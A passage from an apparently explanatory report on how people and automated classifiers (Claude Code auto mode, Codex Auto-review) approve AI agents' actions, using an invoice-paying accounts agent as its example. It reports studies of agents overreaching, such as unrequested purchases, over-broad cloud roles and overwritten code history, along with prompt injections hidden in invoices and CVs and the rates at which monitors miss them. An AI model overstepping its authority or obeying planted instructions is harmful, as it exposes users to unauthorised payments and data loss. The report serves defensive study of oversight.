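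This schedule assumes that users recognise errors when they check and that the agent can redo any step. It would suit matching invoices to orders, but not making the payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later versions could require a check before any high-stakes action, however accurate the agent is.

Asking reviewers too often can also make their answers less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When software sent this reviewer all 125 actions in a test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through, even though the software let some dangerous actions run unreviewed. The simulation shows why requiring approval for harmless payments can weaken the review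 of dangerous ones. But Turan points out that this follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, so a company can't use the result to find its own limit.

An action can be worth reviewing even when the expected harm from that action alone is less than the cost of review, because an unreviewed error can lead to further errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this effect. In one of its examples, the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, yet the lowest-cost policy reviews about a fifth of actions. For the accounts agent, a wrong account number in a supplier's record could send every later payment to the wrong place, so the loss should be counted as the total of those payments.

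### Benefits the formula leaves out

The formula treats p as fixed, but a gate may deter theft. If a dishonest clerk attempts half as many frauds because they know someone else will see every payment, p falls from 0.001 to 0.0005. That saves $2.40 per $4,800 payment before the reviewer catches anything, which is enough to pay for the gate even at d = 0.136. Deterrence works only on people who have something to lose and believe they may be caught, so it won't do much against a stranger who puts hidden instructions in thousands of invoices. A gate can also raise p if staff give the agent riskier work because they assume a reviewer will catch its mistakes.

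Approval also makes a particular person accountable. A treasurer who must sign for a payment has a reason to ask questions first, and the company knows whom to ask if the payment goes wrong. Holding the treasurer accountable is fair only if they had the time and information to decide well. Otherwise, requiring a signature mainly shifts blame to the treasurer from the people who designed the system.

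The company can use the record of decisions to replace the guesses in the formula. It can count how many refusals turned out to be wrong and how long requests waited. The catch rate is harder to estimate, because 10,000 payments may include only ten harmful ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends planting known-bad requests among the real ones. About 200 planted requests would be enough to measure a catch rate of 0.136 to within roughly 5 percentage points.

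The reviewer may also know something that the agent can't find out, such as that the supplier phoned this morning to dispute the invoice. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examine this with an agent that has code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the code is the old kind or the new kind. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these values:

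| Computer | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks without revealing which code it has, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Neither the agent nor the user knows enough to make every decision well, so the best agent sometimes acts without permission even though the user is perfectly rational.

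If the request states which code the agent has, the user can approve exactly the two combinations that work. The average rises to 2, and always asking becomes the best policy. Similarly, a reviewer of the $4,800 payment who knows that the supplier changed banks last week can use that knowledge only if the request shows the account number.

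## Experiments with people approving agent actions

The calculations for the accounts company used catch rates of 13.6% and 60%. In experiments, people have noticed or refused between 9% and 76% of the bad actions they were shown, so it matters how researchers measured each rate and which experiment most resembles an accounts department.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

The 13.6% comes from the largest of these studies. Anthropic wanted to know whether auto mode could replace most of Claude Code's approval prompts. Auto mode is a classifier that checks each tool call and tries to block those that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly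 dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (14%). Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. With this many testers, chance could shift the testers' refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. Under the earlier assumptions about the accounts agent, review is worth its cost for payments above about $9,100 if the catch rate is 17%, and above about $31,000 if it is 5%.

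Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. A tester who clicks through prompts quickly will reach the fiftieth sooner, and may have been careless from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous prompt, or whether the testers who had seen 50 prompts were otherwise like the rest.

The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers had no stake in the code, and developers working on their own projects might check the agent's actions more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

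Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or auto mode wrongly refused commands in this test. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so auto mode might do worse on commands whose danger is harder to see.

The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison also asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For the accounts agent, this would mean credential confinement, which limits the damage whether a person or a classifier reviews the agent's actions.

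### A permitted action that completes a forbidden task

A reviewer could have recognised Anthropic's planted command as dangerous by reading it. Reading the request wouldn't have exposed the problem when an agent was told to send the auditor "summary totals only" and then attached a file built from raw invoice rows. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, meaning an action that looks permitted but completes something the user has forbidden. They contrast it with a local violation, such as a transfer to a banned recipient, which is visible in the request itself.

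The proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software outside the agent records the agent's actual calls and adds each file's origins to the record of anything made from it. If the agent reads the invoice rows and a blank template and then writes report.csv, the ledger lists both as origins, whether or not the agent copied anything from them. This can raise false alarms, but it keeps sensitive origins from dropping out of the record.

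The screen shows the user's original instruction word for word, followed by the file's history and the exact email awaiting approval. A short statement just above the buttons connects the file's history to the email by explaining that "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending the email would transfer that file to the auditor. The statement doesn't call this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the instruction. The reviewer can also open the recorded events that support the statement.

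To test the screen, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each one of four approval screens. Each volunteer judged 12 requests involving email, shared documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the requests were harmful, and these included local and cumulative violations.

| Screen | What it shows | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
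|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact call | The description and all arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log | The call, the user's instruction and every event in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Replacing the bare prompt with the log cut unsafe approvals by 22.5 percentage points, and reorganising the same facts into the ledger cut them by another 8.3. The second reduction is uncertain because only 20 people used each screen. After adjustment for differences between people and between scenarios, the estimate was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have been no better than the log at preventing them.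 There is somewhat better evidence that people decided faster with the ledger, by about five seconds per decision.

Volunteers rated the log and the ledger as much more demanding than the bare prompt. The ledger had no advantage over the log in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps, perhaps because one sentence is too short to explain such a chain. In these cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

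The company could also let the software behind the ledger block requests without asking anyone. A monitor compares the pending action with the user's restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or, if the record is incomplete, "unknown". Hossain and colleagues tested it on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They set it to block both violations and unknowns. Across 240 runs with planted attacks, the agents carried out a forbidden action 110 times without the monitor and 13 times with it. They completed 206 of 240 legitimate tasks with the monitor, down from 214 without it.

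In a separate check of 120 violations, the monitor flagged 107 (89%), missed 7 and returned "unknown" for 6. This is better than the volunteers' 76% with the ledger, but the two tests used different cases. When part of the record was missing, the monitor flagged only 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%, and blocking the cases it marked "unknown" reduced the completion rate for legitimate tasks to 77%. An accounts agent that could also work through an unmonitored browser would leave similar gaps in the record.

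Hossain and colleagues suggest that the monitor decide the clear cases and send the unknowns to a person, stating what evidence is missing. In their check, this would have sent 8 of 240 cases to a person. The accuracy of the monitor's statements would matter a great deal, because the volunteers saw only accurate ones. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice a confident statement that was wrong.

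### Rules that people write in advance

A person could also avoid most prompts by deciding in advance what the agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compares this approach with two others. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel plans. The assistant proposed the same 18 actions to everyone. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, were overreach, meaning that nobody had asked for them.

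One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let 8 run and sent 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the participant. The model never blocked anything, so this group's results show how people respond to a shorter list of prompts. The third group wrote four standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

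| | Approve every action | Model sorts the actions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. Their adjusted rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was 14.5 points lower than the second group's, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts, but the saving in total time was small enough to be due to chance.

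Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most rules left the decision for later. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, 15 ran under "allow" rules and a person approved the other 133 when the prompt appeared.

The higher approval rate at these prompts could partly be a selection effect. For example, participants who had chosen "never" for private information didn't get a prompt about private messages, and they might have been the most likely to refuse. But this can't explain the whole gap. Thirty-one of the 35 participants chose "ask" for spending and so saw the prompt for the lounge pass. Of those, 61% approved it, compared with 32% in the group asked to approve every action. Even counting the actions that "never" rules blocked, 60% of overreaching actions ran in the rules group, compared with 40% in the other group.

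Yan's study can't show why people approved more after writing rules. Perhaps writing them made people feel they had already dealt with the danger. All three groups reported feeling in control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much they had blocked.

Overreach also isn't always harmful. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most people in every group approved, and someone might be glad of the $12 travel insurance. But some people approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to a similar example before the task later got a prompt about the action, and they approved it in 24 of them.

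Another weakness is that the study simulated a single day, with no real money or data. Yan also added people to the rules group after the randomly assigned recruitment had ended. These late additions didn't create the gap between that group and the group that approved every action, because the gap was 25 points in the original random sample, though that sample had only 16 people in the rules group.

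For the accounts agent, the kind of rule most participants wrote would be "ask about every payment", which leaves the reviewer to catch every forged invoice. A rule like "never pay an account that isn't in the supplier's record" would reject some of those invoices without asking the reviewer. Yan suggests that software could help people write narrower rules by detecting patterns in their approvals. For example, it could offer to allow messages to a familiar recipient while still asking about messages to new ones.

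### Checking finished work

People also approve work that an agent has already finished, as when a developer accepts its code. The reviewer then has more to look at than a single command, and usually more time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. On two tasks the agent wrote correct code, and on two it made an error that caused the supplied tests to fail. On the other two it left a silent defect, so the code passed the tests but broke one of the task's requirements. The researchers had told all the programmers that passing the tests didn't guarantee correct code.

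In one task, for example, the agent had to total a member's charges and refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal the error. A programmer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They were rarely in doubt about the ones they missed: in 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Nor had they simply skipped the review. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each one got:

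| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The programmers fixed two more defects without this kind of targeted check. The largest loss came between the first two stages, where people reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases, evidence of the defect was on the screen, but the programmer didn't realise what it meant. An accounts clerk could do the same by carefully confirming that an invoice adds up but never comparing the account number.

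Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Typing speed and the distance they moved the cursor didn't differ noticeably between the two, so a company that monitors its reviewers would learn little from such measures. The 39% rate depends on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

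*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested clearer displays of an agent's work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, who used Magentic-UI, an agent that does research and other tasks in a web browser. In the first study, participants asked the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of those 10, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those six participants noticed.

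In the second study, people often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable. They identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of those steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the two designs.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around that list. It marked each requirement with a tick, a question mark or a cross and linked it to the relevant screenshots. Each participant judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary record of the agent's steps, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface and 72.9% with the ordinary record, a difference of two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, and that they rejected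 two right answers with the ordinary record and none with the new interface.

When people did find an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. They were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 on average with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed. The researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly recorded it as met.

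By contrast, people who used the Cumulative Consent Ledger judged their own accuracy slightly better than people who used the log. The ledger showed what had happened, based on records made outside the agent, and left reviewers to make the judgment. The two studies differ in too many ways to show that this was the reason. Still, a payment screen that shows two account numbers side by side seems safer than one with a tick labeled "account verified", unless software outside the agent verified the account.

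### Why catch rates differ so widely

Part of the difference probably comes from how often something was wrong. This happened half the time in the study by Hossain and colleagues and only once per session in Anthropic's.

In one experiment, people noticed very few attacks even though every task contained one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people three tasks each with an agent that an attacker had compromised. In one task, participants chose the best job candidate with the agent's help, and one of the CVs contained hidden instructions to the agent. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. When the only warning was a disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". The figure was 20.0% with a reminder beside each of the agent's replies and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted suspicious output. The paper gives two different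 sets of group sizes, so the comparison between warnings needs some caution. Participants were also not asked to approve each action, and they might have noticed more attacks if they had been.

A better explanation may be what people thought they were there to do:

| Study | The person's task | Share of cases that were bad | Bad cases caught | Good cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Finish a job with an agent's help | All | 9–25% (noticed) | No good cases |
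| Anthropic | Coding | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Write code with an agent | One-third silent, one-third obvious | 39% (silent defects fixed) | Not reported |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Judge an answer | Half | 54% | 0–8% |
| Yan, approving every action | Supervise an assistant | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Judge requests | Half | 45–76% | 8–14% |

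In the first three studies, people had another task to finish and caught fewer than half of the bad cases. In the other three, their task was to judge the agent, and they caught roughly half or more. This pattern is suggestive but not proven, because no experiment has changed this factor alone and the bad cases also differed in difficulty.

The information on the screen also affects how many harmful requests people catch. The best evidence is from the four approval screens, where the catch rate rose from 45% to 76% while the requests stayed the same. People also catch more when the harm leaves a visible result. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. When the manipulation had an obvious effect, such as an extra item in the shopping cart, 70% noticed and corrected it. But supervising the agent also drew their attention to its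 path and left them less aware of the manipulation around it.

Expertise helped in some studies and not in others. Dissanayake and colleagues found that beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. In the study by Li and colleagues, technical professionals given only the opening disclaimer noticed 6.8% of attacks and other people 9.6%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Li and colleagues think the professionals judged the quality of the agent's output but trusted the way it worked. An experienced bookkeeper, for example, might spot a wrong tax rate but miss signs that the agent had picked up new instructions from an invoice.

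None of these studies put the reviewer's own money or job at risk. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't deserve more effort. But knowing that a task is serious may not be enough to make reviewers catch attacks. Participants in Li and colleagues' study rated a tampered medical report the most serious of the nine scenarios, yet noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. A treasurer who had to answer for a lost $48,000 might do better, but these experiments can't show by how much.

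A clerk who approves payments between other jobs and almost never sees a forged one is more like Anthropic's testers than the volunteers who judged 12 requests in a row. The company should therefore assume a catch rate closer to 13.6% than to 60% until it has measured its own. Setting aside time for review and showing the clerk the supplier's recorded account number would probably raise that rate.

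### Whether fewer prompts restore attention

People who favour standing rules and automated reviewers often argue that fewer prompts would leave human reviewers more attention for the important ones. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that reviewers with more attention would refuse more of the dangerous actions.

Yan's first two groups directly test whether a shorter list of prompts makes people more attentive and so more likely to refuse overreach. Yan assigned people to the groups at random, and everyone in both saw prompts for all seven overreach actions. The first group also saw 11 prompts about required actions, while the second saw only three, so overreach made up 39% of the first group's prompts and 70% of the second's. The second group refused 53.9% of the overreach, compared with 59.6% in the first. That difference could easily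 be chance, but it gives no sign that the shorter list helped. The second group did spend longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds instead of 8, partly because the model had removed the easiest ones.

The rules group also saw fewer prompts than the first group and approved far more of the overreach it was asked about. Writing the rules may have changed people's behaviour in other ways, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of prompts. It does show that people can make worse decisions when they see fewer prompts.

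Eighteen prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Turan's simulated reviewer made no mistakes until after the twenty-fifth request. Yan's result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit for someone who would otherwise answer a hundred prompts a day.

Judging by Anthropic's figures, the benefit could be small even then. Its testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, when they had answered few prompts. If every reviewer performed at that level all day, the catch rate would rise only from 13.6% to about 17%, and reviewing a $4,800 payment would still cost more than it saved. The testers may have brought habits from months of clicking through prompts at work, and a lasting cut in prompts might slowly change those habits. None of these experiments followed people beyond a single session, so they can't show whether this would happen.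 Fewer prompts would still save reviewers' time, which may be reason enough to remove prompts about harmless actions.

Recent experience of failure may affect attention more than the number of prompts does. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. The programmers also fixed more silent defects after they saw their results for the first three tasks (51%, up from 28%), though practice may explain some of that improvement.

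The accounts company plants known-bad requests to measure its catch rate. It could try this by telling reviewers immediately when they approve one. If the effect fades after a single good payment, the company would need to plant bad requests often.

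## How people and automated reviewers approve in deployed agents

Records from products in daily use can show how people approve agents' actions over months of their own work, which single-session experiments can't. But most of these records belong to the companies that sell the agents, and those companies choose what to publish.

As of April 2026, 15 of the 21 production systems in the survey by Wang and colleagues asked a person to approve actions while the agent ran. Most asked about one command or call at a time. ChatGPT Actions asked for a plain yes or no, while Devin, a coding agent, asked people to approve a plan before the work and the code after it. The most common way to reduce prompts was an "always allow" button. Each click lets the agent do more without asking, and few products helped users narrow those permissions later. A well-configured sandbox can reduce prompts without that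 drawback. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure of 84% fewer prompts in Claude Code with sandboxing.

The survey relied on public documentation, so it shows which products had approval prompts but not what people did with them.

### What a 97% approval rate can show

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97% but did not explain the change.

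Neither number proves that people approve without reading, because when harmful commands are rare, the approval rate mostly reflects how often people refuse harmless ones. Suppose 1 proposed command in 1,000 is harmful. A reviewer who refuses exactly the harmful ones approves 99.9% of prompts, while one who refuses 3% at random approves 97%. In the notation used earlier, the approval rate is 1 − [p·d + (1 − p)·f]. When p is 0.001, raising the catch rate d from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point.

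Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual commands. That is plausible, since developers may face dozens or hundreds of command prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. But users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, while they rarely have a preference about how an agent runs a routine command, such as listing the files in a folder. The rejection rate shows that these users are willing to refuse, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in a plan.

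This suggests trying having the accounts agent ask for approval once at the start of a payment run, with a plan listing the 30 payments and their account numbers, instead of prompting 30 times. The software would then have to match each payment to its line in the approved plan.

Users' settings are better evidence that many of them don't want to review each command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Both kinds of rule are very broad, and they are nearly equivalent because a Python program can delete or upload files.

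A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, so even attentive users had almost nothing to review in them. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, though this includes users who clicked it only once.

OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users let Codex run every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its approvals turned off.

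### Experienced users skip approvals and interrupt more

People can also supervise an agent by watching it and interrupting it, without approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

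Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it. The two trends fit that explanation, but the most experienced users may have worked differently from the start. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the following February was using the product several times a day.

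The reasons for interrupting also make the finding less reassuring. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other reasons Anthropic lists are that users had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their requirements. Some corrections probably prevented damage, but the figures don't show how many.

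Interrupting works well when an agent is rewriting a program, because the user can discard the changes. It is much less useful for the accounts agent, which could send the $4,800 in the first few seconds of a turn. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 tool calls made through its public API. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. If the second figure is roughly right, a company that required approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt someone for about 1 call in 125. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67% of calls) than on the simplest ones (87%). Claude made these judgments from individual calls, without seeing what happened before or after, so a person may have reviewed some of the work later.

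According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic used the study's closing recommendations to warn policymakers against requiring approval of every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its own usage data support the point about friction but are weaker evidence about safety, because none of these figures measures how many dangerous actions people stopped.

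### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, the classifier that can replace most of Claude Code's prompts, reviews only some of the agent's actions. Anthropic described the procedure in March:

1. Claude Code first applies fixed rules. Reading and searching files never needs review, and the user's narrow rules, such as one allowing a code formatter, still apply. Claude Code ignores very broad rules, such as one allowing all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
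2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, since developers can review and undo them.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.
4. The classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
5. If that first answer is to block, the classifier considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

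The classifier has more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy or leak data, weaken security, trust unknown code or services, or bypass review on shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked Claude when it tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

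The classifier bases this judgment on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, where an attacker might have planted instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

If the accounts agent had this kind of reviewer, the classifier would receive the instruction "pay today's invoices" and a call sending $4,800 to a particular account. It wouldn't receive the invoice or the supplier's record, so it couldn't check whether the account number was right. It might allow payment of a forged invoice, or it might treat the account as unauthorised by the user and block genuine payments too. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against prompt injection.

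When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and instructions to find a safer approach instead of working around the refusal. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is no user to ask, it stops.

When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent receives the instructions as if they came from the user, so the classifier checks the task before it is handed over. The classifier also checks the second agent's actions before that agent returns its results to the first, in case something it read had taken it over.

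### From preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for Team customers and advised using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic said it would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. By early December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code started in auto mode on every plan, in both the terminal and the VS Code editor.

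Agents gained more access over the same period. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) separates the likelihood of a failure (p in the earlier formula) from the damage it could do (L). By May 2026, the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Better models and safeguards may have made failures rarer, but each one can now do more damage.

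Users can still reserve particular decisions for themselves. Claude Code never automatically approves an action covered by an explicit "ask" rule, even in the mode that bypasses other prompts. It treats attempts to delete critical folders the same way, although users can turn off that protection in that mode. The accounts company could put an "ask" rule on its payment tool and leave the agent's other actions to the classifier.

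### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox and asks before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review on, a second agent answers those requests in place of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this as a change of reviewer that gives the agent no new permissions. The two products differ in several ways:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
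|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions except reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use tools that need approval |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus tool results and the agent's visible updates |
| When repeated refusals stop the agent | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
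| What happens then | Claude Code asks the user | Codex ends the turn |

A reviewer like OpenAI's sees tool results, so it could compare the account number in the payment with the one in the supplier's record, if the agent had looked the record up. It can also look up missing facts itself, though OpenAI says it rarely does. The disadvantage of seeing tool results is that text planted in an invoice would reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

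If Auto-review refuses an action the user wants, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The approval doesn't cover similar actions. The retry also goes through review, and the reviewer can still refuse it if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

In May 2026, OpenAI's default reviewer was still the user. In August, *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) described a new command-line option that hands approvals to Auto-review without a change to the settings file. OpenAI turns Auto-review on for its own staff, but it also requires the sandbox and restricts which websites Codex can reach.

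Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Auto-review approved a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users did, yet in tests it refused about 90% of dangerous actions of one common kind. This is further evidence that an approval rate doesn't show how well a reviewer catches dangerous actions.

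### Testing the automated reviewers

Both companies tested their reviewers on dangerous actions:

| Reviewer | Test cases | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Auto mode, March | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, April | Artificial actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April | Artificial prompt injections to run code, steal secrets or upload data | 0.7% |
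| Auto-review, April | The same, plus injections to delete or alter data | 9.8% |

The two products were tested on different cases, so these figures can't rank them. The 17% comes from the most realistic test, but it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused them or someone had flagged them afterwards, so the test excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed.

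In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent overwrites the change's history. The instruction is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

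The second look cut wrongful refusals from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 ordinary tool calls, but it raised the share of the 52 dangerous actions that were missed from 6.6% to 17%. A company that cared more about missing a dangerous payment than about delays might prefer to use only the quick first answer and have a person check whatever it blocked.

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, test it with attacks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. When Apollo repeated the test, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

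That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with attacks it hadn't, and the unseen attacks give better evidence of real improvement. Among those, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't report whether the new version also blocks more harmless actions. The 7% isn't an estimate for everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points.

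A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times with each model, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. With GPT-5.6 Sol and Auto-review, 5.83% succeeded. At first sight auto mode looks like the far better reviewer, but the results without any reviewer complicate this:

| | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | With the automated reviewer |
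|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

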